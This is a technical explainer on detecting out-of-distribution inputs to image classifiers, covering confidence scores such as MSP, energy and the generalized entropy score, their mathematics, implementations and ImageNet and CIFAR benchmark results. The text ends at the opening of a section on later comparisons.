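# Measuring out-of-distribution detection in classifiers: accuracy, AUROC, false rejection at 95% recall and the generalized entropy score

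## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a classifier's confidence

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of spotting, during use, inputs that belong to none of those classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies, which the system should reject instead of labeling as a dish. In a self-driving car, OOD detection would let the system warn the driver and hand over control when it encounters an object that was absent from its training data.

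*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They computed a single confidence score from the classifier's output and treated low-scoring inputs as suspect, an approach that much later work follows. Researchers usually judge such detectors by in-distribution accuracy, AUROC and FPR95. A method can improve one of these measures and leave another unchanged or worse.

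### From image to predicted class

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, among them airplane, cat, dog and truck. When a neural network trained on it receives a photograph, the bulk of the network (the encoder) turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features, h. A last linear layer then computes one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits, f = Wh + b, where W holds learned weights and b learned offsets. Finally the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

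pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The predicted class is the one with the largest pₖ. Suppose there are only three classes, cat, dog and truck, and a photograph produces the logits 4, 2 and −1. The softmax probabilities are then 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, so the classifier predicts "cat".

The classifier's probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so it cannot answer "none of these". A network that has only ever seen cats and dogs will classify an airplane as one or the other, and may do so with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training rewards a network only for features that separate the known classes, and an airplane may have some of those features. They trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with those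 of the cats, and a detector based on distances between features did barely better than chance.

The softmax function adds to the problem because its exponentials turn a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in the probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

A developer can add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. It worked for bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the two known classes. An extra class helps when the developer can predict what kind of unfamiliar input will turn up, which is often impossible.

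### New classes and changed appearances

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data and belongs to one of its classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input may show a new class, which is a semantic shift, or a familiar class whose appearance has changed, which is a covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these shifts as independent axes and illustrates them with driving. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system trained without bicycles, while night-time is a covariate shift because the objects are the same but harder to recognise.

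If X is the input and Y is its label, a covariate shift changes the distribution P(X) but not the set of labels. A semantic shift changes P(Y), and P(X) changes with it.

Research on OOD detection mostly concerns semantic shift, because the classifier then has no correct label to choose. Under covariate shift a correct label still exists, and it is usually better for the classifier to find it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, therefore counts a blurry photograph of a dog as ID, because the classifier should still label it as a dog.

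OOD inputs also differ in how hard they are to spot. Near-OOD data resemble the ID data more closely than far-OOD data do. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the earlier version of the benchmark, classed data as near-OOD if they differed from the ID data only in their classes, and as far-OOD if they also looked obviously different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the photographs of other everyday objects in CIFAR-100 are near-OOD, and handwritten digits are far-OOD.

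This line is harder to draw for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 very diverse classes. There, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets by how well detectors did on them. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, instead used CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to measure distances between datasets, and sorted them into near, mid and far groups. A set of house-number photographs was in the mid group for CIFAR-10 but the far group for Tiny ImageNet, so the same images can be a harder or easier test depending on the training data.

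### Accepting and rejecting

A detector needs a confidence score S(x) for each input x, and a threshold λ. The rule, in the form that Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, give it, is:

accept x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ; otherwise flag it as OOD.

(Some papers flip the sign so that a high score means OOD, which changes nothing of substance.)

The rule can make two kinds of error. It can reject an ID input, so that a person has to look at a picture the classifier might have labelled correctly, or it can accept an OOD input, so that the system passes on a label that is certain to be wrong. Raising λ makes the rule accept fewer OOD inputs but reject more ID inputs. If the scores of ID and OOD inputs overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors.

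The developer normally has plenty of in-distribution (ID) data but no sample of the out-of-distribution inputs that will arrive later. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) therefore sets the threshold using ID data alone, so that the classifier accepts a high fraction of ID inputs.

### Four confidence scores

The table gives four common scores, all written so that a higher score means the input is more likely to be ID. It also gives their values for the photograph above (A) and for a second photograph (B) whose logits are all 3 lower than A's. Logarithms are natural.

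| Score | Formula | A: logits 4, 2, −1 | B: logits 1, −1, −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | maxₖ pₖ | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| Maximum logit | maxₖ fₖ | 4 | 1 |
| Negative energy | log Σₖ exp(fₖ) | 4.13 | 1.13 |
| Negative Shannon entropy | Σₖ pₖ log pₖ | −0.40 | −0.40 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP, the probability of the predicted class, as a detection score. It can work even when the probabilities are too high, because a detector only needs familiar inputs to tend to score higher than unfamiliar ones. In their noise experiment, the noise images had an average MSP of 91%, which is useless as an estimate of how likely the classifier is to be right. But in about 90% of pairs made up of one real digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher MSP.

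The maximum logit is the classifier's largest raw score before the softmax. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of them nearly alike. If a photograph could show any of five similar breeds of dog, the softmax spreads the probability over all five and MSP drops, even though the photograph is familiar. The largest logit can stay high because logits don't have to sum to one.

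Energy is a smooth version of the maximum logit to which every class contributes a little. Liu and colleagues define it as −log Σₖ exp(fₖ), with the temperature set to 1 as in the table, and use its negative as the score. They show that the logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy. Both quantities tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. This happens with photographs A and B, which MSP does not separate. In a real example from their paper, a CIFAR-10 image and a house-number image had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

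Shannon entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a related score, the divergence of the softmax probabilities from a uniform distribution, and found that its results closely tracked those of MSP. *GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) uses a generalized entropy score, which also measures this spread but is more sensitive to small departures from certainty.

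All four scores rely on a classifier's output looking different when the input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that these scores instead measure doubt about which known class to choose. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and could correctly carry several labels, so the classifier's output is uncertain even though the pictures are ID. When Li and colleagues compared only these pictures with OOD images, the ID picture had the higher score just 60% of the time or so, where guessing would give 50%. The scores also make the opposite error: across 14 ImageNet classifiers, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images, MSP, maximum logit, energy and entropy each accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

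The objection is sound in principle, because rescoring the logits cannot recover a difference that the network never learned to represent. Its importance varies a good deal with the data, as the digit experiment shows.

### Post-hoc and training-based methods

The four scores are post-hoc methods, meaning that they work on an existing classifier without changing its weights. They need no OOD examples, and they cannot reduce the classifier's accuracy because its predictions stay the same. Other post-hoc methods also use the features, or statistics of the training data. That information is unavailable if an outside supplier provides only the classifier's final probabilities, and Liu, Lochman and Zach designed their score for this situation.

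Training-based methods change the classifier itself. A well-known method, outlier exposure, adds OOD images to the training data and penalises the network for favouring any class on them. Liu, Owens and colleagues propose an energy version, which pushes the energy of ID images below one margin and that of the OOD training images above another.

Retraining can improve detection considerably, but it may reduce classification accuracy. In a test by Li and colleagues, outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets with new classes, but accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance fell by more than 10% because the network had learned to assign low confidence to too many inputs. In the CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues, all post-hoc methods have the same ID accuracy, 95.06%, because they share one set of classifiers. The retrained classifiers range from 91.16% to 95.35%.

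### A standard evaluation

A typical experiment uses one whole dataset as ID and others as OOD. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18, a common image network, on the 50,000 training images. They set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for tuning and use the other 9,000 as the ID test set. The near-OOD test images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD images come from four datasets, one each of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

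Borrowed datasets need cleaning first. Tiny ImageNet alone contained 1,203 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes, and a detector that accepted them would have lost marks for being right. After that, the procedure is to compute the score for every test image, ID and OOD, and compare the two groups. The results usually come down to three figures:

- ID accuracy is the share of ID test images that the classifier assigns to the right class, before any rejection.
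- AUROC measures how well the score ranks ID images above OOD images, without choosing a threshold.
- FPR95 measures the error rate on one of the two groups when the threshold handles 95% of the other group correctly, and papers differ over which group is which.

Liu, Owens and colleagues' comparison of MSP with energy shows that these measures can change by very different amounts. They used one CIFAR-10 classifier and six OOD datasets, and their FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted. Switching from MSP to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%. ID accuracy could not change because the classifier was the same.

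The gain from a better score also depends on the ID data. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues replaced MSP with the maximum logit in a classifier that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene, which raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, the same change raised it from 90.08% to 90.22%.

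## How the generalized entropy score is computed

Like MSP and Shannon entropy, the generalized entropy score (GEN) uses only a classifier's softmax probabilities. Liu, Lochman and Zach assume that the usual training losses reward a network for putting all its probability on one class. An input close to the training data should then produce a nearly one-hot output, with one probability near 1 and the rest near 0. GEN measures how far an output is from one-hot.

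### From logits to score

The score has two settings: an exponent γ between 0 and 1, and the number M of classes that enter the sum. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Apply the softmax to the logits.
2. Sort the probabilities from largest to smallest.
3. Keep the M largest and drop the others, without rescaling the ones that remain.
4. Compute p^γ(1−p)^γ for each remaining probability p and add up the results.
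5. Put a minus sign in front, so that a higher score means the input is more likely to be ID.

With p₍ₘ₎ for the m-th largest probability, the formula is:

GEN(x) = −Σ p₍ₘ₎^γ (1 − p₍ₘ₎)^γ, summed over m = 1, …, M

For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Liu and colleagues use γ = 0.1 and M = 100, which they chose by trying a range of values on their test datasets.

Photograph A from the previous section had probabilities of 0.876 for cat, 0.118 for dog and 0.006 for truck. With γ = 0.1 and all three classes in the sum, cat adds (0.876 × 0.124)^0.1 = 0.80, dog adds 0.80 and truck adds 0.60. Truck has less than 1% of the probability but contributes more than a quarter of the sum. The score is the negative of the sum, −2.20. Photograph B has the same softmax probabilities, so it also scores −2.20. A one-hot output would score 0, and three equal probabilities would score −2.58.

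### What makes it an entropy

Without truncation, the sum in step 4 runs over all C classes:

G(p) = Σₖ pₖ^γ (1 − pₖ)^γ

Liu and colleagues define a generalized entropy as a differentiable, concave function on the set of probability vectors. A function is concave if its value at the average of two points is never below the average of its values at those points. Concavity is a natural requirement for a measure of uncertainty. For example, averaging a forecast that is certain of "cat" with one that is certain of "dog" gives a forecast that assigns 50% to each, which is more uncertain than either original forecast.

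G is concave, as required. For p between 0 and 1, p(1−p) is concave, with its peak at one half. Raising it to a power between 0 and 1 keeps it concave, and a sum of such terms is also concave.

Generalized entropy comes from the theory of scoring rules for probabilistic forecasts. A scoring rule sets a penalty for each combination of forecast and outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the penalty is −log q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) defines the generalized entropy of a rule as the penalty that an honest forecaster expects to receive. For the logarithmic rule, this is Shannon entropy.

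A scoring rule can also be derived from a concave function. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) presents a theorem by Gneiting and Raftery that, under mild conditions, a scoring rule is proper if and only if it comes from a concave function, which is the rule's entropy. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* shows how to construct a decision problem whose entropy is a chosen concave function.

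G therefore has its own penalty rule, which is severe at γ = 0.1. If a forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of one in a million, the penalty would be about 14 under the logarithmic rule and tens of thousands under G's rule. Because the penalty is so large, even a tiny probability left on an unlikely outcome adds noticeably to the entropy.

### Distance from a uniform output

The negative of a generalized entropy also measures how far an output is from the uniform vector u, which gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. Liu and colleagues show this using a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance that may change when the two vectors being compared are swapped.

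Because G is concave, a flat plane that touches its graph at some vector q lies on or above the graph everywhere else. The Bregman divergence is the gap between the plane and the graph at p:

D(p‖q) = G(q) + (p − q)·∇G(q) − G(p)

The gap is zero when p equals q and never negative. Now let q be the uniform vector u. G treats all classes alike, so at u its slope with respect to each probability is the same number, κ. The probabilities in p and in u both sum to one, so the middle term vanishes:

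(p − u)·∇G(u) = κ Σₖ (pₖ − 1/C) = κ(1 − 1) = 0

This leaves:

D(p‖u) = G(u) − G(p)

G(u) depends only on the number of classes and is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by −G(p) is the same as ranking them by their divergence from a uniform output. At γ = 1, this divergence is the squared Euclidean distance, Σₖ (pₖ − 1/C)².

The derivation gives the score a clear meaning but does not favour any particular γ, because it also holds for Shannon entropy and every other differentiable concave function that is symmetric in the class probabilities. The choice of γ = 0.1 therefore has to rest on experiments.

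### The exponent γ

The table gives how much a single class adds to the sum for three values of γ. The last column gives the same class's contribution to Shannon entropy.

| Probability of the class | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.1 | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.251 | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.501 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.630 | 0.046 |
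| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.300 | 0.786 | 0.230 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.871 | 0.347 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.300 | 0.786 | 0.095 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.501 | 0.001 |

At γ = 1 the sum is Σp(1−p), which equals 1 − Σp² because the probabilities sum to one. This is the Gini index, the chance that two labels drawn independently from p will differ. It also corresponds to the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by its squared error. *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization* (2017) derives the Brier score from Σp².

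At γ = 0.5, each class adds √(p(1−p)). Liu and colleagues connect this case to boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers and often trains them with an exponential loss. With two classes, the lowest possible expected exponential loss is 2√(p(1−p)), which equals G. Shannon entropy is likewise the lowest possible expected logistic loss. The exponential loss is much larger for confident mistakes. When a classifier is wrong by a margin of 4, its exponential loss is about 55 and its logistic loss is about 4. This is why Liu and colleagues regard the entropy at γ = 0.5 as more sensitive than Shannon entropy, and they lower γ further to strengthen the effect.

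At γ = 0.1, the curve is very steep near 0 and 1 and almost flat in between. A class with a probability of one in a million adds 29% as much as a class with a probability of one half. If γ shrank to zero, every class with nonzero probability would add 1, and the sum would count the classes. Because the softmax gives every class some probability, every input would then get the same score, which would be useless for detection. A small positive γ makes the sum a soft count of the classes with non-negligible probability.

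### Where GEN and other scores disagree

With only two classes, GEN, Shannon entropy and MSP rank all inputs identically. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the larger one determines the other. As the larger probability rises from 0.5 to 1, MSP rises and both entropies fall steadily. Any threshold on one score therefore has an exact equivalent on the others, and all three give the same AUROC and FPR95. GEN can give different results only with three or more classes, where outputs with the same largest probability can divide the remainder differently.

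Consider two outputs of a classifier with many classes. The first has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The second has one probability of 0.9 and ten of 0.01. All other classes have zero probability. MSP is 0.9 in both cases. With γ = 0.1, the generalized entropies are:

First output: 2 × (0.9 × 0.1)^0.1 = 2 × 0.786 = 1.57

Second output: (0.9 × 0.1)^0.1 + 10 × (0.01 × 0.99)^0.1 = 0.786 + 6.303 = 7.09

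Shannon entropy also separates the two. Its values, 0.33 and 0.56, differ by a factor of 1.7, compared with 4.5 for the generalized entropy. A larger factor does not in itself make a better detector, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

The order can change too. A third output, split 0.6 to 0.4 between two classes, is the most uncertain of the three by both MSP and Shannon entropy, which is 0.67. But its generalized entropy is only 1.73, so GEN ranks it just below the first output and far above the one with eleven possible classes.

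This ranking makes sense if the classifier tends to spread probability over many classes for unfamiliar images and over only a few for familiar ones. An ID photograph of a dog that could be either of two similar breeds would produce an output like the third. GEN will do worse if familiar images have many plausible labels, or if an unfamiliar object resembles exactly one known class.

### Why the sum leaves out most classes

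Real softmax outputs contain no zeros, and with many classes the tiny probabilities can distort the score. Suppose 900 of 1,000 classes each have a probability of one in a million. Together they hold less than 0.1% of the probability, but each adds (0.000001)^0.1 = 0.25 to the sum, for a total of about 226. If their probabilities were ten times smaller, they would still add about 180. This difference of 46 is far larger than the gap of 5.5 between the first two outputs above, although these probabilities have no bearing on the classifier's decision.

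Liu and colleagues describe these variations in the tail as small and random, and they cut off the tail to keep them from changing the order of the scores. How well this works depends on M. In the following table, the first two outputs from the example belong to a 1,000-class classifier. The remaining 998 classes of the first output each have a probability of one in a million, and the remaining 989 classes of the second each have one in ten million. (The leading probabilities shrink very slightly to make room.)

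| Classes in the sum | Entropy of first output (0.9, 0.1) | Entropy of second output (0.9, ten times 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| M = 10 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| M = 100 | 26.2 | 24.8 |
| All 1,000 | 252.3 | 204.4 |

When the sum includes all classes, the tail reverses the order by a wide margin. Keeping 100 classes removes nearly all of that margin, but the order is still reversed. Keeping ten restores the original order. A smaller M is not always better, because it can also discard classes that carry information about the input. In this example, M = 10 already drops one of the eleven plausible classes.

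The runner-up classes still dominate the score at M = 100. In plots by Liu and colleagues for Swin, a transformer image classifier, the scores lie roughly between −60 and −40. The most probable class contributes at most 0.87 to the magnitude of the score, and the other 99 classes contribute the rest. A typical contribution of 0.5 from one of these classes corresponds to a probability of about one in a thousand.

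Training can limit how close to zero the scores get. Label smoothing, a common technique, trains the network to leave a little probability on every wrong class. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target for each wrong class is 0.0001, and an output that matches the target exactly scores about −40. Liu and colleagues include label smoothing among the losses that fit their assumption of nearly one-hot outputs. The assumption holds for the largest probability, but at γ = 0.1 the small probabilities also have a large effect on the score.

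Truncation also makes the sum no longer concave, so its link to the Bregman divergence no longer holds. A uniform output over 1,000 classes has 100 terms of 0.501 left after truncation and scores −50.1, while an output spread evenly over 100 classes scores −63.0. The second output is therefore scored as more uncertain, whereas a concave function that treats all classes alike always has its maximum at the uniform vector. The score can be interpreted exactly as a distance from uniform only when M equals the number of classes, but the practical harm is probably small because a trained classifier rarely produces a perfectly uniform output.

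### The score in code

The whole method takes a few lines:

```
function GEN(logits, gamma = 0.1, M = 100):
    p   = softmax(logits)
    top = the M largest values in p
    return -sum(top^gamma * (1 - top)^gamma)
```

Software libraries compute the score differently. DEEL's *Generalized Entropy*, a tutorial for a library of OOD detectors, truncates the sum but omits the minus sign, so a high value means OOD. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gen* also returns the positive sum, but it includes all classes. It replaces any probability below one in ten million with that value. Variation below this limit therefore doesn't affect the score, but each class below it still adds 0.2, which comes to about 200 for a confident prediction among 1,000 classes. Variation in the tail above the limit has its full effect. An ImageNet result from this code is therefore not a test of the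 score that Liu and colleagues recommend.

Cleanlab, a Python library for finding problems in datasets, keeps the 100 largest values by default and warns the user if there are fewer classes than that. It divides the sum by M and subtracts the result from 1, which puts the score between 0 and 1 without changing the order. According to its documentation, the input should be probabilities, but the code then applies the softmax to them again, which flattens the output almost completely. For 1,000 classes, a prediction with all its probability on one class scores 0.4984, while a uniform output scores 0.4989. The uniform output therefore ranks as slightly more familiar, the reverse of the intended order. Passing in logits avoids the problem.

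Developers often divide the logits by a constant, the temperature, so that the probabilities better match the classifier's actual accuracy. This does not change the predicted class, but it changes the small probabilities and can therefore change GEN's ranking of the inputs. Liu and colleagues found that the temperature affected GEN's FPR95 more than its AUROC.

### Rényi entropy

Rényi entropy is another family of uncertainty measures with a single adjustable parameter, here α. Alfréd Rényi introduced it in 1961 as a generalization of Shannon entropy:

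H(p) = log(Σₖ pₖ^α) / (1 − α)

*Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025), a review, lists its main special cases, and *ICAS* (2025), a study of how to detect the training images of image generators, gives the formulas for α = 1 and α = ∞. Several of them match scores that have already come up:

| α | Rényi entropy | Equivalent ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | log of the number of classes with nonzero probability | none, since all softmax outputs tie |
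| 1 (limit) | −Σ p log p | Shannon entropy |
| 2 | −log Σp² | Gini index, or GEN at γ = 1 without truncation |
| ∞ (limit) | −log of the largest probability | MSP |

Rényi entropy thus ranges from MSP at one extreme to a count of classes at the other. Without truncation, GEN also reduces to a count of classes as γ approaches zero, but no value of γ turns it into MSP when there are three or more classes.

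A low α has much the same effect as a low γ. According to the review, low values of α emphasise rare events, which makes the measure useful for detecting anomalies such as malware in network traffic. *Rainproof* (2022) uses the related Rényi divergence to detect OOD inputs to text generators, and notes that α controls how much influence a distribution's tail has.

*A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) gives the Rényi divergence of a distribution p over N outcomes from the uniform distribution as log N − H(p), where H is the Rényi entropy. Since log N is the Rényi entropy of the uniform distribution, this has the same form as the distance from uniform G(u) − G(p).

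GEN differs from Rényi entropy mainly by including the factor (1−p)^γ. When the largest probability rises from 0.9 to 0.999, its contribution to GEN's sum at γ = 0.1 falls from 0.79 to 0.50, while its contribution to the Rényi sum at α = 0.1 stays close to 1. GEN therefore responds directly to small changes in a top probability near 1, whereas Rényi entropy changes only through the probabilities of the other classes. When the sum covers 100 classes, this difference affects only one term, so the two scores should rank most inputs similarly.

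Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier include both in their comparison of detectors and also truncate the Rényi sum to the M largest probabilities. They also test guessing entropy, the average number of guesses needed to find the right class when guessing in order of probability, from highest to lowest. It is 1.10 for the output with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.55 for the output with one probability of 0.9 and ten of 0.01. Guessing entropy needs no truncation, because a class with a probability of one in a million adds at most 0.001 when there are 1,000 classes.

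## What tests of the generalized entropy score have found

Liu and colleagues first tested GEN in the 2023 paper that proposed it. They used six classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with the weights released by the developers. BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50-D are convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ViT, DeiT and Swin are transformers, which cut the image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. The classifiers' ID accuracy ranged from 80.52% to 85.43%.

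The ID images were the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. The OOD images came from four datasets:

- OpenImage-O has 17,632 varied photographs, which its creators selected by hand because they show none of the ImageNet classes.
- Textures has 5,160 images of surfaces and patterns.
- iNaturalist has 10,000 photographs of species that are not among the ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-O has 2,000 photographs of unfamiliar objects that ImageNet classifiers find especially misleading.

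The table gives each score's AUROC in percent, averaged over the four datasets, from the full results that Liu and colleagues report.

| Classifier | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | Shannon entropy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 76.97 | 78.44 | 77.44 | 78.61 | 80.00 |
| RepVGG | 78.02 | 77.47 | 76.29 | 79.01 | 81.33 |
| ResNet-50-D | 77.99 | 75.47 | 71.25 | 78.82 | 82.75 |
| DeiT | 79.44 | 76.77 | 72.81 | 80.61 | 84.61 |
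| Swin | 87.58 | 88.42 | 87.81 | 89.60 | 91.46 |
| ViT | 89.33 | 94.56 | 94.89 | 91.91 | 94.31 |
| Average of all six | 81.55 | 81.85 | 80.08 | 83.09 | 85.74 |

GEN comes first on five of the six classifiers. On ViT, energy and the maximum logit both beat it, and energy also has a lower FPR95 than GEN (22.54% against 26.14%). FPR95 in these experiments is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. The paper also reports averages over just RepVGG, ResNet-50-D, ViT and DeiT: 85.75% for GEN, 82.59% for Shannon entropy and 81.19% for MSP. These are close to the averages over all six classifiers.

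According to the paper's abstract, GEN improves the average AUROC by at least 3.5% over other post-hoc methods. GEN did beat ODIN, an older method that rescales the logits and slightly alters the image, by at least that much (ODIN averaged 81.98%), but it beat Shannon entropy by only 2.65 points.

GEN improved on MSP most on ImageNet-O, the hardest dataset, where it raised the AUROC averaged over the six classifiers from 66.56% to a still poor 73.69%. The average gain was about 3 points on OpenImage-O and iNaturalist. With BiT, a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted 97.30% of ImageNet-O images, so the detector flagged only 2.70% of them, compared with 5% of the ID images.

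### When entropy adds something to MSP

In the table, Shannon entropy beats MSP by 0.8 to 2.6 points, and GEN beats Shannon entropy by another 1.4 to 4.0 points. For ResNet-50-D and DeiT, Shannon entropy improves on MSP by only about 1 point, and GEN adds 4 more.

One likely reason is that Shannon entropy provides little extra information when a classifier is very confident. The table below compares three outputs, using γ = 0.1 and M = 100 for GEN. The entropies are positive, so a higher value means more uncertainty.

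| Output | Shannon entropy | Generalized entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 on one class, 0.001 on another | 0.008 | 1.0 |
| 0.999 on one class, 0.001 spread evenly over 100 others | 0.013 | 31.8 |
| 0.99 on one class, 0.01 on another | 0.056 | 1.3 |

Shannon entropy barely distinguishes the first two outputs and ranks the third as the most uncertain, just as MSP does. GEN puts the second output far above the other two. If a classifier is overconfident on nearly everything, most of its outputs look like these, and Shannon entropy will rank them in almost the same order as MSP. GEN can still rank them differently, but this helps only if the small probabilities contain useful information.

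GEN's particular formula also matters somewhat. Liu and colleagues tested a simpler measure of an output's distance from uniform, the sum of each probability's absolute difference from 1/1,000. Its AUROC, averaged over the four datasets, was 89.08% on Swin and 79.02% on BiT, compared with 91.46% and 80.00% for GEN. The simpler measure did slightly worse than Shannon entropy on Swin and slightly better on BiT.

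### Choosing γ and M

Liu and colleagues varied γ from 0.1 to 0.9 with M fixed at 100. Lower values gave better detection on average, and raising γ rarely helped on any classifier. They also varied M from 2 to 1,000 with γ fixed at 0.1. For most classifiers, detection got worse as the sum included more of the improbable classes, and M = 100 was a good general choice.

ViT was the exception, because including more classes did not harm its results. Liu and colleagues also truncated the energy score to the largest logits, which improved most classifiers but again not ViT. The first table fits this pattern, since energy with only one logit in the sum equals the maximum logit, which beats the full energy score on every classifier except ViT. Truncation is therefore useful beyond GEN, and part of GEN's lead over the ordinary energy score may come from leaving out the noisy tail.

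These sweeps used the same OOD datasets as the main comparison. This favours GEN, because MSP, maximum logit and energy had no settings to adjust. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tuning on test data is unsuitable for real applications. As a check, they kept γ = 0.1 and M = 100 and tested on SUN and Places, two scene datasets they had not used to choose these values. They used 10,000 images from each, excluding classes that overlap with ImageNet.

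GEN still had the highest average AUROC of the post-hoc scores compared, at 83.89%, against 83.08% for MSP, 80.67% for maximum logit and 78.11% for energy. Its lead over MSP was 0.8 points, down from 4.2 on the original four datasets. Tuning may explain some of the difference, but so may the data, since pictures of scenes differ in many ways from pictures of textures and species. The comparison leaves out Shannon entropy, so it cannot show whether GEN's advantage over that score holds on new data.

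The best settings also depend on how the classifier's probabilities have been scaled. With the original logits, GEN had an AUROC of 91.46% on Swin and MSP had 87.58%. When Liu and colleagues halved the logits, which corresponds to a temperature of 2, GEN fell to 87.24% and MSP rose to 88.51%. GEN's FPR95 almost doubled, from 32.27% to 61.46%. (The caption describes these figures as averages over six classifiers, but those for the original logits match Swin alone.) γ = 0.1 and M = 100 may therefore no longer work well after a classifier is recalibrated.

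### Adding information from the features

Several post-hoc methods draw on the classifier's features and its training data:

- Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the average features of the nearest class, allowing for how the features normally vary.
- Residual finds the main directions in which the training features vary and measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside them.
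- ViM combines Residual with the energy score.

Liu and colleagues also multiplied GEN by Residual. The table gives the average AUROC of these methods, in percent, on the original four datasets and on the two scene datasets.

| Method | Original four datasets | SUN and Places |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.55 | 83.08 |
| GEN | 85.74 | 83.89 |
| Residual | 87.42 | 77.03 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.95 | 80.64 |
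| ViM | 90.45 | 83.50 |
| GEN multiplied by Residual | 90.55 | 86.67 |

On the original datasets, all the methods that use features beat GEN. Their advantage was greatest on Textures, where the average AUROC was 93.43% for ViM and 86.19% for GEN, and on ImageNet-O, where it was 83.07% for ViM and 73.69% for GEN. The most extreme case was BiT on Textures, where GEN accepted 77.93% of the texture images and ViM accepted 4.63% when the threshold accepted 95% of ID images. On iNaturalist, ViM and GEN were almost equal.

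The order changes on SUN and Places, where GEN alone beats Residual, Mahalanobis distance and ViM. Feature distances evidently detect some kinds of unfamiliar image very well and others poorly. Multiplying GEN by Residual gave the best result in both columns, which suggests that the two make partly different errors. The product is hardly better than ViM on the original datasets but 3 points better on the scenes.

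Features can also make a detector worse. GradNorm multiplies the size of the feature vector by the output's distance from uniform, assuming that familiar images have larger feature vectors. On Swin, OOD images from iNaturalist nearly always had larger feature vectors than familiar images, so feature size alone gave an AUROC of 4.05%. The full GradNorm score gave 33.79%, still well below the 50% expected from guessing. On BiT, where feature size was more informative, GradNorm reached 86.13% on the same dataset.

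ReAct clips unusually large feature values before the classifier computes its logits, and normally uses the training data to set the limit. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that sets the limit from the current image alone, so it can be used when the training data are unavailable. Adding this version to GEN raised the average AUROC from 85.74% to 86.04%, while adding the standard version raised it to 87.25%.

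### Later comparisons

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared GEN with 21 other scores on smaller datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, and a version of CIFAR-100 that merges its classes into 20 groups. They used VGG-13, a convolutional network they trained in three ways, and a ViT pretrained on other data. They repeated each kind of training with five random seeds.

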